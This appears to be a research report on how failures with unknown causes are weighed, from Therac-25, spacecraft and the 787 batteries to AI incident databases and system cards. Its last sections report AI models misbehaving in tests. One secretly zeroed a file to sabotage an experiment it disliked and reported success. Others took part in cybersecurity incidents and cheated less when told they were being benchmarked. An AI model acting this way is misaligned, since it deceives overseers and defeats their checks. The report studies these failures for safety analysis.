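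Some people had asked for protection that did not depend on knowing the cause. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to measure the turntable's position, and Canadian regulators requested one in November. The regulators also wanted certain malfunctions to force a full reset, so that operators could not just continue treatment. AECL did not install the device at that time. It reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three.

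The FDA took a similar view only after six overdoses. In February 1987 it had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment until the company had completed a plan that included a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL had already traced two software faults and announced corrections, but an FDA director wrote that he was not convinced these were the only ones.

Leveson and Turner conclude that one of the serious mistakes was to believe, without adequate evidence, that the cause of an accident had been found. That seems right, but AECL also had a commercial interest in a narrow explanation, hospitals did not hear about one another's accidents, and the law at the time required manufacturers but not hospitals to report injuries. Even without the microswitch theory, AECL might have found some other reason to keep its machines running.

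### Red flags in spaceflight

A spacecraft team usually cannot repair its product after launch, so it has to decide beforehand what to do about every odd result in testing. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds robotic spacecraft, used a rule for this on missions including Viking, Voyager and Galileo. Its *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports* gives every failure report two ratings. The first is for how badly the failure would have affected the mission if it had happened in flight. Engineers rate this effect as negligible, significant or major, ignoring any backup systems. The second rating is for the cause and the correction.

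| Rating | Is the cause known? | Will the correction surely work? | Red flag if the effect is significant or major? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | Yes |

The last column depends entirely on the correction. Whether or not engineers know the cause, a failure can get a red flag if they doubt the repair, but not if they are confident that the symptom cannot return. For each red flag, the project manager must sign a statement explaining the failure and the reasons for accepting the residual risk, and the failure comes up again at later reviews. Fewer than 5% of reports reach this stage, so managers can give each one some attention.

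If the developer of the coding agent used this rule and rated a lost file as significant, the wrong deletions would get a 4. The overwrites would get a 3, because the team understands them but expects its fix to prevent only 80% of them. Both would get a red flag. If the team could show that asking permission reliably prevented wrong deletions, their rating would drop to 2 and they would lose the red flag, even if the cause were still unknown. This is close to the result the expected-harm formula would give, because knowing the cause doesn't affect the rating by itself.

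The weak point of the rule is the word "surely". AECL was very confident in its microswitch repair and could easily have rated the Hamilton overdose a 1 or a 2, which would have kept it off the list. The laboratory therefore had other people check the ratings. According to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Problem/Failure Report Independent Review/Approval*, the project's system engineers review every report with an unknown cause, and reliability specialists review the rest as well. Contractors' judgments about their own repairs were evidently not reliable enough to use alone. On one mission, reviewers changed the risk ratings of 25% of contractors' reports, and about a quarter of those changes, or 6% of all the reports, involved major issues.

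NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *Guideline for Forming and Operating Failure Review Boards and Anomaly Review Boards* (2019) defines a red flag more broadly. It applies the label to a failure whose root cause engineers cannot determine or correct, to an "unverified failure", which left no evidence beyond the first observation, and to a failure that the project cannot duplicate with the resources it has. These conditions often overlap. Each one makes the failure a candidate residual risk, and the investigators' report should list the remaining explanations and state plainly that the board could not do what it set out to do.

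At Goddard, the inability to reproduce a failure is a reason to keep it in view, whereas a software developer might close such a report. The guideline also tries to prevent such cases by telling staff to stop work after an unexpected event, record the state of everything and not even reconnect a cable, because hasty troubleshooting can destroy the evidence. Investigators should look for facts that would disprove their favourite explanation, since "chances are fair that initial theories will not hold".

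Goddard would red-flag a failure that has an unknown cause but a reliable correction, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory would not. Goddard's caution makes sense if the same hidden cause might later produce a different symptom. But a manager who has to consider many red flags may give each one less thought.

There is little evidence about how well either rule works. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory calls its system "time-proven", but nobody has compared missions that used it with similar missions that did not. NASA managers did the opposite with the space shuttle. In 2003 Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing seven astronauts, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which it had pictures. Managers had grown used to this and treated it largely as a maintenance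 problem. The board thought that the precise reasons for the fatal loss of foam might never be known. Managers gave too little weight to a high failure rate that was not fully explained, but probably more because so many missions had landed safely than because they did not fully understand the cause.

### The 787 batteries

The Boeing 787 was one of the first airliners to carry large lithium-ion batteries. Before regulators approved it, Boeing estimated that a battery cell would vent, releasing gas or smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2014) traces this estimate to the record of similar cells from the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa. About 14,000 of them were in industrial use, and none had failed.

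The amount of data may have been adequate. The battery has eight cells, so for it to vent less than once in 10 million hours, each cell must fail less than once in 80 million hours. Showing this by the rule of three takes about 240 million hours of cell use without a failure, which 14,000 cells running continuously would reach in roughly two years. But the cells were in industrial use, and GS Yuasa's analysis did not examine whether that resembled use in a 787.

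Boeing also concluded from a test in 2006 that a short circuit inside one battery cell would not spread to others, and that only overcharging could cause a fire. In the test, engineers drove a nail through a cell, which heated up and smoked but did not set off its neighbours. The battery was not electrically grounded, although it would be in an aircraft. When Japanese investigators later repeated the test with a ground wire, the overheating spread.

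On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked 787 in Boston. Nine days later, another began to overheat during a flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu. The whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours.

| | Venting events per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Predicted | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Observed by January 2013 | 2 in 52,000, or 1 in 26,000 |
| Observed by January 2014 | 3 in 250,000, or about 1 in 83,000 |

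If the prediction had been correct, the chance of two or more events in 52,000 hours would have been about 1 in 74,000. Two events are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and the exact 95% interval runs from roughly one event per 215,000 hours to one per 7,200 hours. But even the lowest rate in that range is more than 40 times Boeing's prediction. It was possible to tell that the estimate was wrong without knowing why the cells had failed. The third event happened a year later, and the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) concludes that the calculation behind the original estimate was probably inappropriate.

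The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced a review of the aircraft after the Boston fire, then grounded the American fleet on the day of the Takamatsu landing. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013) required operators to modify the battery system or take other approved action "before further flight", which kept the aircraft on the ground because no approved modification existed. The directive stated that the cause was still under investigation. Two Japanese airlines had already stopped flying their 787s that day, and regulators in other countries followed the FAA.

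Boeing then had to fix the 787's batteries without knowing exactly what had gone wrong. It identified 80 possible causes, according to *Root cause of Boeing battery problems to remain unknown*, from Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers. The BBC's *Dreamliner* quotes Larry Loftis, who managed the 787 programme, as telling reporters that "it is possible we will never know the root cause". Loftis said that best practice in that situation was to address every potential cause.

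In April the FAA (2013) let the aircraft fly again once operators had installed three layers of protection. The first made cell failure less likely, for example by reducing the electrical stress on each cell. The second put insulation between the cells so that a failure would be less likely to spread. The third sealed the battery in a steel enclosure with a titanium duct leading out of the aircraft. The first layer depended partly on guesses about the cause, but the enclosure would contain heat and smoke whatever the cause was.

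On 14 January 2014, a battery cell overheated in a modified 787 parked at Narita airport, near Tokyo. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) found that the other seven cells still worked and that nothing outside the enclosure was damaged. Investigators took several cells apart and found metal particles, wrinkled foil and a speck of what might have been lithium, but could not show that any of these had caused the overheating. The measures meant to stop a cell from failing had not prevented this failure, but those meant to limit the damage had worked. The final reports on Boston and Takamatsu attributed each event to a short circuit inside a cell, but investigators could not establish what had caused the short circuit in either case.

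This case counts against the underweighting claim. Regulators grounded an entire model after two unexplained failures, and they did not require a full explanation before letting it fly again. But these failures were easy to take seriously, because people dread a fire on an aircraft, the news was widely reported, and the FAA already had a numerical limit to compare with what had happened. The coding agent's deletions have none of these features.

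The engineers did not know why a cell had short-circuited, but they knew that it had, how heat travelled to the next cell, and how smoke could reach the cabin. They needed that knowledge to design the insulation and the duct. Containing a failure seems to require some understanding of how it does harm, even when its origin is unknown. The coding agent's team knows that a wrong deletion does harm by destroying the only copy of a file, so it could keep a backup of everything the agent deletes.

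### No fault found

The 787 failures left burnt batteries to examine, but the evidence in aviation is more often a warning light that has since gone out. A mechanic removes the unit that seems responsible and sends it to a workshop. If it passes the tests there, the workshop labels it "no fault found" and usually returns it to stock for use in another aircraft.

Many of these units are healthy. The mechanic may have removed the wrong box, or the fault may lie in the aircraft's wiring. But some faults appear only when a unit is cold or vibrating, and others come and go. Suppose a unit misbehaves on average once in 50 hours and the workshop tests it for two hours. Even if the test reproduced flight conditions perfectly, the faulty unit would pass about 96% of the time. The label accurately records that the workshop found no fault, but the next mechanic can infer very little from it about whether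 the unit is healthy.

When airlines cannot explain a unit's failures, they can use its failure record. They track units by serial number and look for "rogue" units that are repeatedly removed from aircraft. If healthy units of some type stay in an aircraft for an average of 10,000 hours, the chance that one will be removed within 500 hours is about 5%. The chance of this happening three times in a row is about 1 in 8,600. A large fleet might produce one such unit by luck, and the airline should check that the unit was not going back into the same faulty aircraft each time. If it was not, the airline has good reason to scrap the unit, even though it has passed every test.

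Without this kind of tracking, a clean test can be mistaken for proof that a fault is gone. Indonesia AirAsia Flight 8501 crashed into the Java Sea in December 2014, killing all 162 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2015) found that the system limiting the rudder's movement had malfunctioned 23 times in the previous year, at shorter and shorter intervals. Mechanics had often reset or tested the system and returned the aircraft to service when the fault did not reappear. Investigators found cracked solder in the system that could intermittently break the electrical connection.

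The rudder fault should not have brought the aircraft down by itself. It produced four warnings during the flight, and after the fourth the crew apparently tried to clear the warning by cutting power to two flight computers, which disconnected the autopilot. They then lost control. But the 23 malfunctions were strong evidence that the unit was faulty, and the airline could have replaced it without finding the cracked solder. The committee criticised how the airline analysed its maintenance data. The airline may have neglected an unexplained failure rate, or nobody may have put the 23 reports together and noticed the rate.

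### Childbed fever and heart drugs

People at Semmelweis's hospital in Vienna knew that more women died of childbed (puerperal) fever in the First Clinic than in the Second. A commission blamed rough examinations by medical students, and the hospital halved the number of students. Deaths fell briefly and then rose again. As at Hamilton, the authorities had acted on a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

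In May 1847 Semmelweis had doctors and students wash their hands in a chlorine solution. His book *The Etiology, Concept, and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (1861) reports that the First Clinic lost 459 of 4,010 patients (11.4%) in 1846 and 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) in 1848, about the same rate as the Second Clinic that year. Many senior doctors were still not persuaded. Semmelweis proposed that decaying matter from corpses entered the women's blood, but this mechanism fitted badly with the medicine of the day. Most doctors thought childbed fever had many causes, including something in the air. Carl Levy, who ran a maternity hospital in Copenhagen, objected that the amounts of matter involved seemed far too small to do such harm. Germ theory, which could have answered that objection, came later.

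Semmelweis's case is the classic example of doctors rejecting good statistics because they lacked an acceptable mechanism, but there were other reasons for the resistance. Semmelweis waited until 1861 to publish a full account and was abusive to critics. His theory also implied that doctors had been killing their patients, which few of them can have wanted to hear. The critics mostly accepted that women were dying at a high rate but rejected his claim about the cause. They could have adopted hand-washing as an easy precaution without believing the theory.

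Semmelweis's first explanation, that the infection came from corpses, was also incomplete. Carl Hempel recounts in *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966) that Semmelweis and his colleagues examined a woman with a festering cancer and then, after only routine washing, twelve other women, eleven of whom died. Infection could also come from living patients, but a hospital that strictly followed the original theory would have used chlorine only after autopsies.

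About 140 years later, cardiologists made the opposite mistake by trusting a mechanism without enough evidence about deaths. Patients who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable that they would save lives, and American doctors were already prescribing them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

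Before the trial's main comparison, researchers tried the drugs on each patient and enrolled only those whose extra heartbeats the drugs suppressed. The first step of the proposed mechanism therefore worked in everyone who took part. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports that over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

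The investigators had stopped giving patients the two drugs in 1989, as soon as the excess of deaths was clear, although they did not know its cause. The 1991 paper still described the mechanisms as unknown. The investigators had given an unexplained death rate more weight than the well-supported mechanism by which the drugs were expected to help. They could detect the excess only by comparison with the placebo group, because heart attack patients often die suddenly and a doctor who lost one on flecainide would naturally have blamed the disease.

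The researchers continued the trial with a third drug, moricizine, which also suppressed the extra beats. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it. The researchers stopped that part of the trial early too.

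## What do AI incident databases record about causes and rates?

Public records of AI failures almost never include how many times a system was used, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. The researchers who ran the heart-drug trial noticed the extra deaths because they knew how many patients had taken each drug. People who have never seen inside the AI system inferred most of what the records contain about technical causes.

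### How an event becomes a record

The AI Incident Database is an archive run by a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a public document about an event, usually a news article but sometimes a court filing or a regulator's notice. An editor decides whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. By November 2026, the incident numbers on the database's front page had reached 1,828.

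The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) limits the database to specific events that caused or nearly caused harm. An AI system must have contributed enough that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. At least one source must also support the "mechanism", meaning the system's role in the harm, for example that a chatbot invented a legal citation which a lawyer then filed. Editors do not need to know why the chatbot invented it.

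AI incident databases can therefore include failures whose cause is unknown. On 9 November 2026, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall on its first day of service. Nobody was hurt. The city gave the cause as "Unknown (currently under investigation)", but it did not neglect the accident. It suspended the trial service until it had investigated and confirmed that the bus was safe.

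However, a failure rate normally does not qualify as an incident. Editors exclude errors that occur only in testing, and they classify studies that report a pattern without identifiable events as "issues" rather than incidents. The coding agent's six deletions in 2,000 test runs would not qualify, nor would the 0.3% rate, but a later deletion of a student's thesis would qualify if a newspaper covered it.

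### Counts without a denominator

The AI Incident Database is very incomplete, even as a count of failures. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out that a small chance of hallucination can affect thousands of people when a product has millions of users. Most of those cases will never appear in a public report. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

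Aviation safety can be measured in deaths per passenger mile, which have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database's account of its criteria. Some robotaxi companies publish the miles their cars have driven, but most AI products have no equivalent.

Without a measure of how much AI is used, a rising incident count is hard to interpret. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI incidents in the database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. If AI use doubled each year while incidents rose by 50%, incidents per use fell by a quarter each year. If use rose by only 20% a year, incidents per use rose by a quarter.

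The editors' work also affects the count. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that they added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 and 148 in the next three months, an increase of 36%. Some of these events happened well before the editors added them, so the increase does not show that AI systems failed more often in the later period.

The OECD runs a separate monitor of AI incidents in the news. OECD (2025) notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This figure at least has a denominator, but total AI news is the wrong one for judging safety, because the share would fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices, even if the systems failed as often as before.

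### Inferring a cause from similar incidents

News reports seldom reveal why a system failed. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, proposed a way for outside experts to infer it, called the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy. Their example is a case in which Facebook mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" in Arabic as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. An expert would label it in four main steps:

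1. Read the reports and label what the system was for, in this case translation.
2. Look up earlier incidents involving the same goal, such as one in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy".
3. Use the reports, the earlier incidents and general technical knowledge to label the system's likely methods. One article said that Facebook had switched to neural networks.
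4. Look up incidents involving the same methods, and label the likely technical causes. For the Facebook case these were "distributional bias", a skew in what the system learned from, and "limited training data". One article had mentioned that Arabic's many dialects make it hard to translate.

The annotator marks each label "known" if it is almost certainly right and "potential" if it is probably right. They also support each label with a passage from a report and, where needed, a comment explaining their reasons.

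This is a sensible way to form a hypothesis, since translation systems built in similar ways probably fail for similar reasons. But an annotator can complete all four steps without learning anything from Facebook about what went wrong. The method is also partly circular, because labels on old incidents become evidence for labels on new ones. If early annotators wrongly blamed limited data for several translation errors, later annotators would be more likely to do the same, so ten incidents with that label would not be ten independent findings. The supporting passages and comments give later annotators a chance to catch such mistakes.

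In the first batch, expert annotators labelled 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database at the time. They gave each incident an average of 3.78 failure causes, and marked 48.68% of their labels as known and the rest as potential. These percentages seem to include labels for goals and methods as well as causes, and an annotator nearly always knows a system's goal. The published averages imply about 304 labels, including 49 for goals. If all the goals were known, about 39% of the other labels were.

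Pittaras and McGregor found that an annotator could classify an incident in three to five minutes once suitable labels existed, whereas the investigations of the Boeing 787 batteries took more than a year.

### What the labels explain

Annotators had applied the taxonomy to 188 of more than 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists the most common labels. In July 2026 the five most common in each group were:

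| "Known" failure | Incidents | "Potential" failure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalization failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

An incident can have several labels, but the most common label applied to only about 4% of the roughly 1,600 incidents then in the database.

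Some of the labels that annotators most often mark as known describe things an outsider can see. For example, anyone who reads a chatbot's false answer can tell that the chatbot generates misinformation. The labels they most often mark as potential mostly concern training data or the training process, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. So "known" may often mean that the annotator knows what the system did, but not why.

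"Generalization failure" is a borderline case. It means a system performed badly on inputs unlike those it learned from. An annotator could apply it to the coding agent's deletions, but the engineers would still not know which projects were at risk or what to change. "Limited training data" is more useful in the Facebook case because engineers could test it by adding more examples of the dialect and seeing whether the errors became rarer.

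In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak similarly distinguish an incident's observable features from its underlying causes. They warn that taxonomies often rely too heavily on observable features, and suggest that finding the causes may require information about a system's inputs, outputs, training data or internal weights. A vague label could also satisfy readers without telling them anything, as the bare assertions of a mechanism did in the experiments on twins and tsunamis.

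The taxonomy has no field for an unknown cause, although an annotator can mention one in a comment. A blank may mean that nobody has examined the incident, that an expert examined it and could not tell what went wrong, or that there was no technical failure to find because the AI worked as intended, as in a scam that uses a deepfake. Researchers therefore cannot use the number of blanks as a count of unexplained failures.

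Pittaras and McGregor suggest treating disagreement among annotators as a sign that a failure is hard to diagnose. That would help, but annotators who share a mistaken assumption will agree with one another. Databases might do better to record directly whether anyone has looked for the cause and what stopped them from finding it. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to outsiders from facts that are unattainable, for example because the system's logs no longer exist. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers have poor incentives to share what they find. Legal duties to report serious incidents may make more facts available, but they cannot recover missing logs.

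### The OECD and MIT records

By late 2026 the OECD's monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, roughly nine times as many as the AI Incident Database. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models pick out events involving AI harm, then write a summary of each and fill in details such as the type of harm, its severity and the country.

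The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days and probably misclassifies later ones as separate events. That is long enough to capture the peak of news coverage, but investigators usually need much longer to find a cause. If officials in Toyooka announce in the spring what caused the bus crash, the monitor may list their explanation as a new incident and leave the original one unexplained. Editors of the AI Incident Database would add the explanation to the existing record.

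The OECD also plans to let people submit incidents directly, using a standard form described in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The form has 29 items, seven of them mandatory. In one mandatory item, submitters state how the AI system is related to the incident. The choices are direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or misuse, human error, failure to comply with the law, and "other", with space to explain.

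Someone who does not know the answer can write "unknown" under "other", but many people will probably choose a listed answer instead, as the fault-tree experiments suggest. Questions about the training data, the model and how to reproduce the incident are optional. The form also asks how widely the system is deployed, on a scale from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. This helps somewhat in judging exposure, but a company with a thousand users could give the same answer as one with a hundred million.

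The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents a third record, the AI Incident Tracker. The tracker uses language models to reclassify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, so it is not an independent count. Its "causal taxonomy" records only who or what was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. A wrongly deleted file could be fully classified as "AI, unintentional, after deployment", and engineers would still not know why the AI deleted it.

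The tracker is more useful for showing how many incidents involve a technical failure. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that about half of the reported incidents were intentional, and the largest category was malicious use, mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Many of these incidents need no technical explanation, because the AI worked as the user intended.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study in which two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a problem for anyone using the records to decide which failures matter most, because severity is part of the expected-harm formula. However, ten incidents are too few to measure agreement precisely.

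### Reports on medical devices

Medical devices have a more formal reporting system. American manufacturers must report certain adverse events to the FDA, and doctors and patients may report them voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines the reports on about 950 devices that use AI and concludes that the system is insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness.

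The relevant reports are difficult to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* notes that the naming systems for medical devices have no codes specific to AI, so researchers had to screen many records by hand. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of a treatment that does not involve AI, explains that MAUDE does not include the number of devices in use or procedures performed, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it alone. A MAUDE report also cannot establish that the device caused the injury.

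The Reuters article *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes the TruDi Navigation System, which helps surgeons operate on the sinuses. In roughly its first three years, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the manufacturer announced in 2021 that it had added AI, there have been at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. If those cover four or five years, reports per year rose between seven- and tenfold.

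Reports may have increased because surgeons used the device far more often or became more willing to report problems, so the increase does not show that AI made the device more dangerous. But the lack of a confirmed cause is not a reason to dismiss the reports. The manufacturer presumably knows roughly how many devices it has sold, and could check whether sales had grown nearly as fast as reports.

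There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of AI device reports that lack a cause. One would be hard to produce because a stated cause may be only the manufacturer's guess, as when the Therac-25's manufacturer blamed a microswitch. The standard codes also leave the cause unclear, because they identify the part of the device that had a problem but not the reason. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, for example, sorts reports into 27 broad types of device problem, one of which covers both ordinary software and AI.

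*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) explains that recall records include a cause determined by the FDA. But a device appears in these records only after its manufacturer has decided to correct or remove it. If companies are more willing to recall a device when they can identify the fault, a study based on recalls will make failures look better understood than they are.

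### Do explained incidents get more attention?

If the overweighting claim is right, incidents with an identified cause should attract more reports, annotation and follow-up than equally serious incidents without one. No known study has measured this. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks how news coverage shifts among 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, but does not compare incidents by whether their cause was identified.

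The AI Incident Database already provides the data for a first attempt. Its complete contents can be downloaded, and its *Apps and Summaries* page links to a list of every incident with its reports. Simply comparing the number of reports for incidents with a "known" failure label and those with only "potential" labels would be misleading, because the attention could have produced the explanation. When many journalists investigate an incident, they uncover more technical detail, which makes it easier for an annotator to mark the cause as known.

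A better study would classify incidents by whether their cause was known before measuring what followed. Researchers could read only the reports published in the first week and sort incidents into those with a confirmed cause, a proposed cause or no stated cause, leaving out deliberate misuse. They could then track what happened over the next six months, comparing incidents that were similar in severity, type of system, country, prominence of the company and amount of first-week coverage. The people rating severity would have to be unaware of whether anyone had found a cause, since a good explanation might make the harm seem worse.

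The number of reports in the AI Incident Database is a poor measure of press coverage, because its editors prefer sources that add new facts over copies of the same story. The OECD's groups of articles would be a better measure for the first few days, and a general news archive would be better after that. To measure follow-up, researchers could use the database's records of responses, such as suspending a system or issuing a fix. They should count investigations separately, because an unknown cause is a reason to open one.

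If 50% of explained incidents and 30% of unexplained ones led to a fix or a restriction, a simple comparison would need only about 93 incidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Matching and missing data would raise that number.

Researchers looking for neglect of unexplained failures would learn more from when companies restrict systems than from when they fix them. Explained faults are often easier to fix, but a company can suspend a system without knowing what is wrong with it. If companies suspended systems less often after unexplained failures than after explained failures that did equally severe harm, that would be some evidence of neglect. To show that companies had given unexplained failures too little weight, researchers would also need to know how often each kind of failure occurred, which would require the developers' own records of use.

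## How do AI developers report failures found in evaluations and red teaming?

AI developers know how many times they ran a test and how often the model failed it, so they can publish the failure rates that public incident databases lack. They do this mainly in system cards (long reports that accompany a new model) and in periodic risk reports. These documents contain many numbers, but readers often cannot tell how common a failure would be in use, why it happens, or whether it affected the decision to release the model.

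### Five reported failures

The table below compares five failures that developers and researchers reported in summer and autumn 2026. The first comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and the next two come from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The fourth comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The fifth comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a research report on models from six developers.

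The table deliberately includes both ordinary failures and ones that bear on catastrophic risk, so it is not a random sample. For the two system cards, it shows only what the executive summary gives alongside each failure, because a busy decision maker is most likely to read that part. The chapters it summarizes contain many more figures.

| Failure | Rate | Denominator | Uncertainty range | Cause | Consequence for release |
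|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models' conduct in cybersecurity tests | No | No | No | No | Higher risk rating, but model released |
| Opus 5.5 answering single harmful requests | "Slightly" worse than Opus 5 | No | No | No | None stated |
| Opus 5.5 obeying malicious requests as an agent | Worst of the models compared | No | No | No | None stated |
| Shortcuts that a Google model took without mentioning them | 11.2%, rising to 36.4% | Share of shortcuts, total not given | No | Yes, with a comparison run | None, because the model was not for release |
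| Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaging a fictional experiment | 55% | 20 runs | Yes, for open and secret interference together | Partly | None, because this was research |

The summary gives neither a rate nor a cause for the failure with the clearest consequence. After its models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. Its investigators had only partly explained the incidents, so in this case a partly unexplained failure led to more caution, although Anthropic still released the new model.

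The summary gives no cause for the two Opus 5.5 failures either, and mentions no consequence. The difference probably has more to do with how severe the failures were than with whether they were explained, since a slightly worse record on questions about illegal drugs is much less alarming than breaking into real computers. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards that protect the released product, so customers should see fewer failures than the testers did.

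Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues separately that known misalignment will do little expected harm and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist unnoticed. People in the fault-tree experiments gave too little probability to causes that were not listed, and a separate argument about unknown problems should make that error less likely. A failure that the company has counted but cannot explain would presumably fall under known misalignment, where its cause should not matter.

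Readers may not know what to do with even an exact rate. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2, its November model, scored high for "evaluation awareness" in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A high score means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does little to estimate whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody knows in which direction to correct the other results.

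Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, asking what result on the biology tests would have put the model in the next risk category. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not reach that category. Anthropic published counts from the tests. In one exercise, for example, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model.

The STREAM reporting standard is meant to fill gaps like these. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it report what a test measures, how they graded it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability, how uncertain the scores are, and how they reached their conclusion. A version for ordinary failures would also need to cover whether anyone had looked for the cause and how they had checked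 it, because "cause unknown" could otherwise mean either a month of failed investigation or no investigation.

### What a red-team success rate measures

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which they got the model to do something it should not. This rate depends on which prompts they tried, how many attempts they allowed and who judged the results, so it is not the same as the model's failure rate in use.

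The sabotage result in the table shows how much the choice of prompt matters. Lynch and colleagues wrote fictional workplace scenarios, had an automated auditor run them with different models, and kept the ones that produced striking failures. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked for a research team that was about to train a model in a way Gemini had objected to. Gemini secretly replaced a crucial file with zeros, so the experiment did nothing, and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions.

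Over 20 runs of the scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered 19 times, 11 of them secretly. The 95% interval for secret sabotage runs from about 34% to 74%, using the same method as the researchers. But this is the uncertainty about one scenario that they had developed partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate in use depends on how often customers create each kind of situation:

failure rate in use = sum over situations of (share of uses × failure rate in that situation)

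A red team measures how often a system fails in a few situations chosen because failure seemed likely. A 55% failure rate in the sabotage scenario would add 5.5 sabotaged jobs per million uses if one use in 100,000 resembled that scenario, and 550 if one in 1,000 did. The experiment doesn't measure how common such uses are, so we can't tell from it which figure is closer.

Low failure rates need the same care. Ten of the other models never secretly sabotaged the experiment in 20 runs each, but a model that did so 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without doing it. Lynch and colleagues also warn that a model might score well only because they had not found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

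A small change to a prompt can greatly change how often a model cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two Claude models on a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Neither of Fable 5.2's rates is obviously a good estimate of how often it would cheat for customers, whose prompts rarely describe a task as part of a benchmark.

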